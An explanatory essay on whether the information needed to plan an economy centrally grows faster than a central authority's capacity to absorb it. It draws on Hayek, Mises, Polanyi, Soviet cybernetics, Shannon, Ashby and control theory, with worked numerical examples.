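# The information problem in central economic planning: does the knowledge an economy needs outgrow what a centre can take in?

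## What is the information problem in central planning?

In central economic planning, a single authority, the central planner, decides what an economy produces and who gets it. The information problem is how that authority could learn enough to decide well. The people who run farms, mines, shops and households hold the relevant facts, which change from day to day. Economists have argued since the early twentieth century over whether a planner could gather these facts. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, made the best-known case for doubting it. Later writers extended his argument, claiming that as an economy grows, the information a planner needs grows faster than the planner's ability to take it in.

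### A shortage of tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, imagines that a source of tin has disappeared somewhere in the world, or that someone has found a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning firm that doesn't know the cause sees the higher price and uses less tin. Some firms switch to a substitute, whose price then rises, so its other users use less of it too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know why tin became scarcer.

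If supply falls by, say, 5 per cent, a planner doing the same job would want to cut the uses of tin that people will miss least. That requires knowing how much output each user would lose from a small cut and from a large one, what the user could switch to, and who else wants that substitute. If 10,000 firms use tin and each describes the consequences of ten possible cuts, the planner needs 100,000 figures. If the firms would switch among five substitutes, each with 10,000 users of its own, the planner needs another 500,000. The planner also needs figures for the alternatives to those substitutes, and some of the figures will be wrong by the next month.

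In the market, each firm needs one new number, the price of tin, besides what it already knows about its own business. This comparison slightly understates the communication a market needs, because buyers and sellers have to form that price through bids and offers. Still, nobody has to collect the 100,000 figures.

### From Barone's equations to Hayek's essay

The dispute is called the socialist calculation debate. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) begin their hundred-year history of it with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises in 1920. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had already written down, in 1908, the equations that a "Ministry of Production" would have to solve if the state owned the capital. Hayek later published them in English in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a volume he edited with contributions from Pierson, Mises and others.

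Barone's equations contain technical coefficients, the amounts of each input that go into one unit of each output. He thought that if these amounts were fixed, the ministry could collect everyone's schedule of what they would buy and sell at different rates of exchange, then solve a set of linear equations. He called the work gigantic but not impossible. Real producers can make the same good with more labour and less coal, or the reverse, and Barone held that nobody could find the cheapest mix on paper. The ministry would have to experiment at full industrial scale, keeping the plants that worked and scrapping the failures, roughly as competing firms do. So part of the information a planner needs does not exist until somebody runs the experiment. Bradley and Mosca (2014), in *Enrico Barone's 'Ministry of Production'*, credit Barone's article with showing that an efficient planned economy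 is possible in theory, and remark that many people cite it but few read it, though its closing pages are much less encouraging to planners than that reputation suggests.

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that machines, coal and factories would have no prices in a socialist economy, because the community owns them all and they are never traded. People could still trade their rations, and if one cigar exchanged for five cigarettes the planner would learn something about what people want. Mises gave the example of a new railway. Building it uses up labour, iron, coal and machinery, and running it makes some goods cheaper to transport. Without prices, the planner has no common unit for comparing the savings with the outlay, and can only guess. Even perfect communication with every factory would not solve this problem, because on Mises's account the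 missing prices only come into being when owners trade.

He made two exceptions. One was the household, where a father can oversee everything from start to finish, an early hint that size makes a difference. The other was an economy in which nothing ever changes, which he thought could not exist.

Hayek's closing essay in the Pierson and colleagues volume considered how much information a planner would need. Even to do only about as well as competition, he wrote, the planner would have to treat nearly every machine as a separate kind of good, because its usefulness depends on its wear and location. The same was true of every batch of goods in a different place or packing. The planner would also need the engineers' technical knowledge, much of which is a knack for finding new solutions rather than a stock of facts, and lists of what consumers would buy at every possible combination of prices.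 The planner would then have to solve for unknowns numbering "at least in the hundreds of thousands", more than anyone could work through in a lifetime with the means of 1935. Computers have since transformed the problem of calculation, but the problem of collecting the data is more or less unchanged.

Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, two economists sympathetic to socialism, replied in the later 1930s that a planning board could set the prices of capital goods itself, raising the prices of goods that ran short and lowering the prices of goods that piled up. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, read Hayek's 1945 essay as mainly an answer to Lange and Lerner.

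### What Hayek claimed in 1945

Hayek's objection to central planning was that no single mind ever holds all the information a planner would need. The facts exist only as scattered fragments, incomplete and often contradictory, in the heads of separate people. He accepted that with all the data in hand, finding the best plan is a problem of pure logic, and even that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the result that prices bring about. His claim that knowledge is dispersed doesn't depend on the size of the economy. It would be as true of a village as of a continent, though the problem would be easier to solve in a village.

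Hayek then argued that much of this knowledge is hard to pass to a planner. A planner can hire scientific experts, who may well be the best custodians of their kind of knowledge, but other people hold the knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples were a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows about openings that will be gone next week. He said such knowledge cannot enter statistics, because a statistician produces a total by combining things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. This argument about what is lost in summaries is often confused with the stronger idea of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state.

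Speed matters to Hayek because he thought, much as Mises did, that economic problems arise only from change. If a plan could stand for years, a slow centre would do little harm. But when a supplier fails to deliver, somebody has to step in at once, and Hayek did not believe people could report everything to a board, wait for it to combine the reports, and act on its orders in time.

Hayek claimed less about quantity in the essay than its reputation suggests. He wrote of the "economy of knowledge" of the price system, meaning how little each participant has to know to act correctly, and compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials. He also asked whether it is easier to bring all the scattered knowledge to one authority or to bring each person the little extra they need to fit their plans in with everybody else's. That question is about which of two amounts is smaller,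 and he stated no law about how either grows. He came closest when he described the problem as how to use resources on a scale beyond any one mind's control, which assumes that a mind has limits but doesn't quantify them.

### Bits, capacity and growth

Turning this into a claim about growth requires a unit of information. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) supplied the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities a message can single out, so a teletype machine with 32 symbols sends 5 bits per symbol (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32), and a warehouse that reports its stock as one of 1,024 levels sends 10 bits.

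Channel capacity is the greatest rate, in bits per unit of time, at which a link can carry information reliably. A teletype that sends ten symbols a second has a capacity of 50 bits a second, or five of those warehouse reports. Reports from 100,000 warehouses would take about five and a half hours to send over that line, which is fast enough for a planner who wants daily figures but not hourly ones. Errors lower the capacity. In Shannon's example, a link that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred at random has a real rate of 919 bits a second. He proved that coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, but that no coding can do so above it.

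Shannon deliberately left meaning out of these units, so a false stock report counts the same as a true one of the same length. The units also don't measure how much of a message the receiver can use. An ordinary broadband line today carries about a million times what that teletype did, but somebody or something still has to use what arrives. Following the economist Herbert Simon, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig distinguish sending information from using it. They argue that even if a firm could send its head office everything, no human brain could consider it all. A decision-maker's processing capacity is the amount of information it can use before the decision is due.

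Doubling the size of the economy doubles a quantity that grows linearly and quadruples one that grows quadratically. If a quantity grows exponentially, each single addition to the economy multiplies it by a fixed factor. The table gives one example of each. The stock figures grow linearly. An input-output matrix, which lists how much of each good goes into making one unit of every other good, grows quadratically. The exponential example is the list of consumer demands that Hayek described in 1935, simplified so that every good has only two possible prices, high and low.

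| Number of goods | Stock figures, one per good | Entries in an input-output matrix | Price combinations in the demand list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion |

Anyone who says that a planner's needs "explode" ought to say which column they mean.

### Total communication and the load on the centre

Much of the argument depends on whether one measures total communication, which is every message anyone sends, or the load on the centre, which is only the messages that must pass through the central authority. Planning can reduce total communication and still overwhelm the centre.

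Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the case for a hub by counting links. If n units all coordinate directly with each other, they need n(n − 1) links, counting each direction separately. If each deals only with a headquarters, they need n. For 1,000 firms, that is 999,000 links against 1,000.

Firms in a market don't all talk to each other, however. If each of the 1,000 firms deals with 20 suppliers, the market has 20,000 links, still twenty times as many as the hub. But an average firm deals with only 20 suppliers and 20 customers, while the hub deals with 1,000 firms. If the economy doubles to 2,000 firms, the average firm still has 40 partners, while the hub has 2,000. The planned economy has fewer links in total at both sizes, but the market puts less burden on its busiest participant, by a margin that widens with size. (The example assumes that firms don't need more partners as the economy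 grows, which is open to question.) The total number of links therefore doesn't show whether a centre can cope.

### The growth claim as a proposition

Popular versions of the claim tend to be loose. According to *The information in the price*, an essay from ECAEF, a foundation devoted to Austrian economics, the gap between what people know and what an authority can gather grows "faster than any centralising effort can close it" because circumstances change all the time. Constant change is a good reason to expect a heavy flow of information, but it is not, by itself, a reason to expect the flow to outgrow the capacity to receive it. In his notebook *Planned Economies*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, himself a market socialist, makes a more careful claim about computing. In every formal version of the planning problem he knows, the difficulty grows faster than the number of variables, so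 a plan that is feasible for one small entity becomes much harder for many of them combined.

To state the claim in testable form, let n be the size of the economy, counted in goods or producers. Let R(n) be the information that must reach the centre before each decision is due for the plan to do about as well as a market would. Let C(n) be the amount the centre can receive and use in the same time. The claim is that R(n) is greater than C(n) for every n above some size n*.

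Whether the knowledge an economy needs outgrows what a centre can take in depends on how both the requirement, R, and the centre's capacity, C, change with the number of goods, n. If R is n² and C is 1,000n, the centre copes up to 1,000 goods and fails after that. R doesn't have to grow faster than linearly for the centre to fail. If R is only 10n but C is stuck at a million, it fails beyond 100,000 goods. Nor does faster than linear growth in R guarantee failure, because a richer economy can pay for more cables and staff, and C might grow as n² too. The result also depends on growth over time. If n grows by 3 per cent a year, n² grows by about 6 per cent, and a centre whose capacity improved by 20 per cent a year would pull further ahead every year.

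The growth of R needs its own proof, which must concern the least information a planner could manage with. Counting the messages in a wasteful method of planning is not enough. Hayek's demand list, for example, covers every combination of prices, but a planner who could ask repeatedly would need people's answers only at the few combinations worth trying. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction (2013)* proves that in some cases people who all report once to a planner, at the same time, must send exponentially more information than people who can exchange messages back and forth. This is a strong result against a planner who asks only once, but it leaves open what a planner who keeps asking can do.

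C, the amount a centre can take in, needs its own kind of evidence because it depends on organisation and equipment as much as on theory. A ministry can divide the work among many people, so C depends on how far it can do this before its departments have to spend their time informing each other. The size of n*, the number of goods at which R overtakes C, also matters. A theorem about all sufficiently large economies is of little use to a planner if n* is a trillion goods and the economy has ten million. If traders in a market also miss things and react late, a fair comparison should count in R only what a planner needs to match them, as Hayek allowed in 1935.

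Computing the plan is a further problem, because a centre could hold every figure and still be unable to work out what to do with them. Conversely, Albrecht (2023) argues in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* that faster computers do not change the amount of information a planner needs. The inequality does not capture Hayek's point about the kind of knowledge involved, because R(n) counts messages. If the manager of the canning firm knows something about her machines that she cannot put into a message, it is missing from R(n) for every n, and a centre with spare capacity would still have to plan without it.

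## How fast does the information a planner needs grow with the economy?

A planner's need for information may grow faster than the economy, one reason being that everything in an economy has to fit with everything else. Ten producers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so ten times the producers means about 110 times the pairs. The philosopher Michael Polanyi based an argument against planning on this in 1948. Soviet cyberneticians had a similar rule, and management writers have a formula that grows faster still. The counting is correct in all of them, but it is much less clear that anyone running an economy has to deal with all the pairs.

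### Polanyi's 100,000 firms

Polanyi, a physical chemist who had turned to economics and philosophy, claimed that in an economy of n productive units, n times as many relations need adjusting in a given time as a central authority can adjust (quoted in Bladel 2005, *Against Polanyi-Centrism*). By this estimate, if one authority took over 100,000 businesses, the rate of adjustment would fall to about 1/100,000 of its usual value, and production would fall with it.

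*Michael Polanyi's Vision of Economics* (Festré, 2019) reconstructs the derivation, which begins with a pyramid of authority. One leader has three subordinates, each of them has three, and each of those has three more. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 lines between a superior and a subordinate, or 1.44 per person at the bottom. Adding levels hardly changes this figure. With n people at the bottom it is 1.5 × (1 − 1/n), which is always below 1.5.

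Polanyi then let the people at the bottom adjust directly to each other. If nine people each take account of the other eight, there are 9 × 8 = 72 relations, or eight per person. With n people, there are n − 1 per person. Dividing this by the pyramid's figure per person gives 2n/3, or 9n/10 if each superior has ten subordinates instead of three. Polanyi's "n times" is therefore right apart from a constant factor, and 100,000 firms under a pyramid of threes would make about 1/67,000 of the market's adjustments. He said the exact figure and formula were unimportant, so long as the reduction amounted to a standstill.

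In Polanyi's account, a pyramid manages so little because he credits it with one relation per line of command, as though a superior dealt with subordinates one after another and each order settled a single matter. His football example, reprinted in his selected papers, *Society, Economics, and Philosophy* (1997), works the same way. Eleven players who adjust to each other at every moment face a team whose players must wait for their captain's orders by radio. The captain's team is paralysed because one person does in sequence what the other team's players do all at once.

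If each of 100,000 managers makes one adjustment a day, and a lone controller also makes one, the controller makes 1/100,000 as many adjustments as the managers do together. But a ministry with 5,000 officials working at the same time would reduce the shortfall to a factor of 20. The officials would also need time to keep their decisions consistent with each other. How much time depends on how many of the firms' dealings are with firms overseen by a different official.

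One order can also direct many actions, as when a captain calls out a formation and the whole team moves. In *The Government of Dynamic Systems* (1948), a draft from his archive, Polanyi concluded that a public authority has to work through general laws, since each of its commands must cover a very large number of actions. For him this was a reason to leave specific decisions to the market. It also means that the number of commands doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of actions, although a general rule fits any particular case less well.

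Goodman, in *A Free Society*, notes that Polanyi's objection, unlike those of Mises and Hayek, would stand even if the centre had every price and every fact, because it concerns the number of decisions. In the terms set out earlier, Polanyi was mostly arguing that C, the amount a centre can handle, is small, and he counted relations, whereas an argument about R would count messages. Jacobs (1997), in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*, reports that Polanyi thought his verdict was harsher than Hayek's. Hayek didn't see a difference. According to Bladel, he wrote to Polanyi in November 1948 that the new argument beautifully supplemented his own.

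Some of Polanyi's own examples of tasks that defeat a planner don't involve n(n − 1) relations and grow only about linearly. He pointed out that a good shake packs a sack of potatoes more tightly than engineers could in weeks of work with a cross-section of every potato. But each potato touches only the few around it, so a sack twice as big has about twice as many contacts. In the 1948 draft, a committee of zoologists has to work out how many rabbits each part of the earth can support by surveying every valley and hillside for soil, climate and predators. Releasing a few pairs of rabbits would do the job better. The survey is hopeless, but twice as much land would make it only about twice as long.

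Polanyi also thought that a hierarchy was the right way to run an army or a mine, because a superior can divide such a task in stages and hand the pieces down. This suggests that the share of adjustment that happens between a hierarchy's branches is a better measure than n, because a hierarchy struggles when that share is large.

Polanyi also argued from history. The Soviet attempt to replace the market in 1920 had ended in paralysis, and since the later Soviet economy functioned, he inferred that it could not really be centrally directed. Goodman gives this some support, reporting that Polanyi found Soviet planning had largely become a matter of forecasts, with instructions to beat the last target by a few percentage points. But this reasoning allows no counterexample, because it concludes that any economy that functions is not centrally planned.

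### Links, and what travels along them

Polanyi's ratio grows with n only because he assumes that every firm adjusts to every other. If each of the 100,000 firms instead had 40 partners, as in the earlier example of the hub, the ratio would be about 27, compared with 1.5 relations in the pyramid. A centre that fell short by that factor would be in serious trouble, but the factor would be the same for a thousand firms as for a million.

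Polanyi could answer that firms affect each other well beyond their direct partners. They do, as the tin example showed, but the firms there responded to a price, and none had to communicate with all the others. The figure of n − 1 relations per firm describes how far an effect spreads, not how many messages anyone sends.

A hub needs only n links, but each may have to carry more messages than a link between two firms would. If each of 100,000 firms has the same thing to tell everyone, such as how much spare capacity it has, it sends the hub one message, and the hub receives 100,000. If each firm has a different matter to settle with every other firm, it must send 99,999 messages, and the hub receives about 10 billion. The firms would have sent each other as many without a hub, so the hub reduces the number of links but not the traffic. If each firm has only 40 partners, the hub receives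 4 million messages, and that number grows in proportion to the number of firms.

The formula that grows fastest comes from V. A. Graicunas, who wrote on management in 1933. Festré traces to him the idea of a "span of control", the number of relations one authority can keep adjusted. For a superior with n subordinates, Graicunas counted n direct relations, n(n − 1) relations among the subordinates, and n(2ⁿ/2 − 1) relations with the subordinates in groups. Five subordinates give 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relations, and ten give 5,210. The total grows exponentially, but it counts every possible group, and a manager does not have to meet all 1,023 groups that ten people can form.

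### Twelve million products

The number of possible pairs is largest when the units are products. The economist Alec Nove wrote that in 1983 the Soviet Union had 12 million different products, counting each type of ball-bearing and each size of brown shoe separately, and close to 50,000 industrial establishments, plus farms, building enterprises and shops. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) uses Nove's count to show how large the planning problem is.

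An input-output matrix with a row and a column for each of 12 million products has 144 trillion entries. If 50,000 establishments shared the work of reporting them, each would have to supply nearly 2.9 billion figures, which is impossible. But almost all the entries would be zero, because most products are not used to make most others. A shoe, for example, contains no ball bearings. If each product takes 100 inputs, only 1.2 billion entries are nonzero. An average establishment makes 240 products, so it would report 24,000 figures, which is tedious but possible.

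The figure of 100 inputs per product is an assumption. With 1,000 inputs per product the total would be 12 billion, still 12,000 times smaller than the full matrix. How fast the total grows depends on whether the number of inputs per product rises as the list of products gets longer. If it stays at 100, doubling the number of products doubles the number of figures to collect, but if it rose in proportion to the list, doubling the products would quadruple the figures.

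Tables that group products into industries can be misleading here, because grouping hides empty cells. If a statistician sorted the 12 million products into 120 industries of 100,000 each, the cell for one industry's use of another's output would be filled if any product in the first used any product in the second. Most of the cells could therefore be full even though the detailed table was almost empty. Coarse tables are also of little use for running factories. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who developed linear programming, made this complaint about the tables of Wassily Leontief, the economist who pioneered them. Shalizi agrees that a planner has to separate goods until everything within a category can substitute for everything else in it.

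Indirect dependence between products doesn't add to the data a planner must collect. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 0.02 tonnes of steel for tools and rails. To deliver 100 tonnes of steel, the economy needs 50 tonnes of coal, which takes another tonne of steel, which takes another half tonne of coal, and so on. The totals come to about 101 tonnes of steel and 50.5 tonnes of coal. Although the chain never ends, the planner has to be told only the two input requirements to work out the rest. Short recipes therefore keep down the data that has to reach the centre, but they don't break the economy into separate problems, which matters for computing time. As Shalizi points out, all production draws on the same limited supply of labour.

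Nove's count of 12 million goods is also too low because it leaves out differences in place, date and quality. Like Hayek in 1935, Shalizi counts a winter coat in Smolensk and the same coat in Moscow as different goods, because the plan would otherwise ignore transport, and he calls a thousand places a very conservative number. Goods that spoil, or that people need on a particular occasion, also have to be distinguished by date. The table below assumes a thousand places, 52 weeks and five grades of quality.

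| What counts as a separate good | Number of goods | Entries in a full matrix | Entries at 100 inputs per good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 12 million | 144 trillion | 1.2 billion |
| Product and place | 12 billion | 1.44 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 trillion |
| Product, place and week | 624 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 62 trillion |
| Product, place, week and quality | 3.1 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 312 trillion |

In the last row, even the short recipes add up to 312 trillion entries, more than twice the full matrix in the first row. Here the definition of a good affects the total more than the growth rate does. The extra categories multiply the total by 260,000 whatever the size of the economy, so they don't change the growth rate unless the number of places, dates or grades rises with the economy.

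Much of that total would be repetition. Factories don't make every good in every place, and a recipe for shoes is usually the same in April as it was in March. A sensible planner would therefore ask only for changes. If 1 per cent of the 1.2 billion basic figures changed each week, the centre would receive 12 million corrections, or 240 from each establishment. If 20 per cent changed, it would receive 4,800 from each. It would also need reports on stocks, breakdowns and orders, which change much faster than recipes. The amount of information therefore depends as much on the rate of change as on the number of goods, which fits Hayek's view that economic problems arise from change.

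### The Soviet square law

According to a rule attributed to two Soviet cyberneticians, the information theorist Aleksandr Kharkevich and the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, planning information grows at least as fast as the square of output. The Soviet Communist Party's 1961 programme promised a sixfold rise in industrial output within twenty years. Under this rule, that would require at least 36 times as much planning information. If planning had occupied 2 per cent of the workforce at the start and planners had become no more productive, it would have occupied at least 72 per cent at the end.

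Polanyi treated numbers like these as a reason to abandon central planning, whereas Glushkov wanted to keep it and rebuild it around computers. The state never carried out his scheme, OGAS, as he first conceived it (Pikhorovich, 2022, *Glushkov and His Ideas*).

The square law is about output, but counts of pairs are about products or firms, which need not grow in step with output. If a country doubles its output by making twice as many of the same shoes, its planner needs no new recipes. If the number of products grows as output to the power a, and the number of inputs per product grows as the number of products to the power b, then the number of recipe figures grows as output to the power a(1 + b). A square law therefore requires a(1 + b) = 2.

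With the extra identical shoes, a is 0 and the number of recipe figures doesn't grow. If all growth comes from new products and each still takes about 100 inputs, a is 1, b is 0 and growth is linear. If a and b are both one half, the exponent is 0.75, so the planner's task grows more slowly than the economy. If the number of products grows in proportion to output, recipe figures alone grow with the square of output only if b is 1. Every product's list of ingredients would then have to lengthen in proportion to the number of products, which is hard to believe of shoes or bread.

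More plausibly, the information a planner needs could grow with the square of the economy's size if products changed more often as they became more numerous. If a richer economy has twice as many products and each changes twice as often, the centre receives four times as many corrections, even though no recipe has become longer. Fashion, research and made-to-order goods could all contribute to this. The number of products could also grow faster than output for a while if factories made smaller batches of more things, but average output per product would then keep falling.

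When an economy's output doubles, the information a planner needs also depends on whether the growth came from population or from income per person. If a country doubles its population at the same income per person, it may have about twice as many shops, stocks and local breakdowns to report while making much the same list of goods. If it doubles its income per person with the same population, it may have about as many shops as before but a longer list of goods.

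Nove's figure describes one country in one year, so it doesn't settle any of this. Estimating a would require counts of products in economies at different levels of income, or in one economy over several decades. Estimating b would require matching records of who supplies whom. The counts would have to use one definition of a product throughout, because a statistical office that starts to distinguish more kinds of ball-bearing will record more products even if the factories haven't changed, and a richer country can probably afford a more thorough statistical office.

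### What can be proved

Under fairly mild conditions, a planner who makes every decision needs information that grows at least linearly with the number of producers. Suppose each of n producers knows one yes-or-no fact that nobody else can guess, such as whether its main machine is working, and each combination of answers calls for a different plan. There are then 2ⁿ combinations and 2ⁿ right plans. A centre that always receives fewer than n bits cannot tell all the combinations apart, however the producers word their reports, so it will sometimes choose the wrong plan.

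If every producer had a separate fact of this kind about each of the others, there would be n(n − 1) independent facts and the centre would need a bit for each. The same proof would then show that the information it needs grows with the square of the number of producers. Polanyi assumed that our economy is like this, and the square law needs either his assumption or one about faster change.

Some facts do matter only to one pair of firms. A foundry may know, for example, how much variation one engine builder will accept in a casting. But in an economy of 100,000 firms, a foundry might have such facts about 40 firms and none about the other 99,959. If the number of close partners per firm rises slowly with the size of the economy, the information grows a little faster than linearly. If it rises from 40 to 80 when the number of firms doubles, the information quadruples. Finding the growth rate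 would therefore require records of suppliers and customers in economies of different sizes, with the same definition of a partner in each.

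## How much information can a central authority take in?

A growing economy would eventually overwhelm a centre of fixed capacity, but a government can add telephone lines, computers and officials. How much this helps depends largely on how long the officials take to combine their separate pieces of information.

### Disturbances and responses

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats regulation as a game on a table of outcomes. A disturbance from outside fixes the row, the regulator responds by choosing a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. If there are nine possible disturbances and the regulator has three responses, there will be at least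 three possible outcomes (9 ÷ 3). To get the same outcome every time, the regulator needs nine responses.

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the variety left in the outcomes, measured in bits, is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's responses. A regulator can't match its responses to disturbances it has not detected, so Ashby concluded that its power to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

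One of his exercises illustrates this with invented but plausible numbers. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day, or 10 million bits in all. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits, less than 6 per cent of what he would need to answer every manoeuvre. Even with perfect intelligence he could not answer them all, because he can dictate only 500 bits of orders a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits. A centre's capacity to send instructions can therefore limit it as much as its capacity to receive reports.

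Ashby applied the law to whole societies only briefly. He wrote that an economist trying to prevent a slump may have to choose which aspect of the economy to work on, because a regulator of fixed capacity can exert only limited control, however it rearranges itself. He also concluded that Hitler's supposedly total control over Germany amounted to the power of one man, though he added that the future would have to test this. It may be true of Hitler alone, but his ministries, party and police also detected disturbances and responded to them. As with Polanyi's lone controller, the conclusion depends largely on whether one counts the regulator as a person or as an organisation.

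Ashby thought the difficulty came from the variety of disturbances, not from size itself. Variety usually rises with size but can be much smaller than it looks. If one frost damages a thousand orchards, a planner can learn most of what happened from one weather report. Stocks also help, because a factory with a month's supply of tin can ignore a delivery that is a week late. A planner with fixed capacity can look for regularities like the frost or accept a lower standard of control. To apply Ashby's law numerically to an economy, somebody would have to measure how much independent disturbance remains after accounting for regularities and stocks.

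A planner could also do without reports on causes and respond to shortages as they appear, as Lange's planning board would. Ashby's example of such a regulator is a water bath with a thermostat, which reacts to a cold flask only when the temperature drops. Regulation of this kind cannot be perfect, because errors are the regulator's only source of information, so the better it works, the less information it receives. But small errors can provide enough information to prevent large ones.

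### Errors that grow

Control engineers have worked out how much information it takes to contain the kind of disturbance that grows until someone intervenes. Suppose a controller knows only that a tank's temperature lies within a range 8 degrees wide, and any deviation from the target doubles every hour. After an hour, the range is 16 degrees wide. A one-bit message that shows which half of the range the temperature is in brings it back to 8. With less than one bit an hour, the controller's uncertainty grows without limit, and eventually the deviation does too.

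If deviations grow by a factor a in each period, the controller needs log₂ a bits per period. For a deviation that grows by 10 per cent a day, this is 0.14 bits a day, or roughly one yes-or-no message a week. When a system has several unstable parts, their growth factors multiply together to give the growth of the whole region of uncertainty, so their logarithms add. Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, a short note on control over digital links, give the general rule, the data-rate theorem. With λᵢ for the growth factor of the i-th unstable part and continuing small shocks, a controller can keep the system bounded only if the rate R satisfies

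R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum covers every part whose growth factor exceeds 1 in size. For n independent parts that all grow by a factor a, the requirement is n log₂ a, which is linear in n. Tangled connections between the parts don't give a discount. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter show that each unstable growth factor requires its own stream of messages.

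The minimum can be very small. If deviations in the supply of 12 million products each grew by 10 per cent a week, the planner would need about 1.65 million bits a week, which an ordinary broadband line could carry in a thirtieth of a second. But this would only stop the deviations from growing without limit. Gupta and Murray also give a lower limit on the size of the remaining errors. It contains the factor 1/(1 − 2^(−S/n)), where n is the number of parts and S is the number of spare bits above the minimum. With 10 spare bits, the factor is 2 for ten parts and 145 for a thousand. To keep the errors from growing as n increases, the spare capacity must also grow in proportion to n.

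These engineers were writing about sensors and controllers, and applying their theorem to an economy would take a good deal of work. It would require estimating which deviations grow if the centre does nothing, and how fast. Many shortages shrink because buyers and sellers deal with them locally. The theorem in this form also assumes a linear system, in which effects are proportional to causes. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that similar methods can handle staying near one point, staying within a region and recovering from any starting position in linear systems, but that these are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear ones. A planner could also satisfy the theorem while running the economy badly, for example by keeping the supply of shoes stable but mediocre.

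The standard theorem also assumes that the sensor measures the system exactly and that information is lost only on the way to the controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same minimum applies when information is lost in the measurement itself. If the instruments provide less information about the unstable parts than the growth rate requires, no method of estimation or control can keep the errors bounded. In a planned economy, the factory's own records are the instruments. If a factory records only tonnes of steel while the steel is getting more brittle, a faster line to the ministry won't help.

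### A fixed capacity spread thinner

Many of the quantities a planner tracks won't grow without limit, but the planner still needs to know them accurately. Suppose the centre can take in C bits a day and wants to track n independent quantities, such as the demand for n goods. Each varies from day to day with the same Gaussian distribution (bell curve), and the loss from an error is proportional to its square. The best use of one bit halves the standard deviation of the planner's error about a quantity, which cuts the variance to a quarter. If the planner divides the capacity equally, each quantity gets C/n bits a day, and a share 2^(−2C/n) of its variance remains as error. The table uses C = 100.

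| Quantities to track | Bits for each | Share of variance left | Total variance removed (one quantity's variance = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 25% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 87% | 129 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98.6% | 138 |

The planner can know ten quantities almost exactly, but with a thousand to track, knows next to nothing about each. The last column approaches a ceiling of about 139 (2C ln 2). So as the economy grows, a centre of fixed capacity learns about the same amount in total, spread over more quantities. Equal division is best here only because the quantities are alike. A planner who cares more about steel than buttons will give steel more of the bits and accept larger errors on buttons. If the quantities move together, as with the orchards, the planner has fewer separate quantities to track.

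The American economist Christopher Sims applied Shannon's measure of capacity to ordinary people's decisions, an approach known as rational inattention. People come across much more information relevant to their spending and saving than they act on, and Sims models this as a channel of limited capacity between what they could see and what they do. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, found that this limit can play much the same role in a model as a cost of adjusting, which would help to explain why people respond slowly to news. The table above depends on losses growing with the square of the error. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, a research agenda for the field, notes that bell-shaped uncertainty is the best kind to be left with under such losses, but that other losses can call for very different kinds.

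Traders in a market have limited attention too. Sims criticizes models that restrict how much investors can learn from other sources but let them see prices perfectly, even though reading a price to infinitely many digits would take infinite capacity. A fair comparison has to count the capacity traders use to read prices. Even so, the market has an advantage in the example. If a thousand traders can each take in 100 bits a day and each follows only ten goods, then each of the 10,000 goods has a trader who knows its state almost exactly. A centre with a thousand officials could divide the goods in the same way and know just as much in total, but the officials would then have to combine what they know into a plan.

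### Hiring more officials

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many managers it used and by the delay between receiving information and making a decision. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, describes the simplest way to divide the work. To total eight reports, four officials each add a pair, two more add the results in pairs, and one adds the last two figures. This takes three steps instead of the seven that one official would need alone.

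Adding up n reports takes n − 1 additions, but enough officials working at the same time can finish in log₂ n steps, rounded up. Reports from 50,000 establishments take them 16 steps, compared with 49,999 for one official working alone, and doubling the number of establishments adds only one step. A planner who wants totals can therefore handle a larger economy by hiring more officials, at a cost that grows in proportion to the economy and with a delay that grows far more slowly.

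Radner's own model gives a less favourable result because officials also spend time reading each other's messages, so sharing the work among more people to speed it up takes extra labour. In the most efficient hierarchies in his model, every manager, including the one at the top, handles the same amount of raw data, and some managers report directly to a superior several ranks above them.

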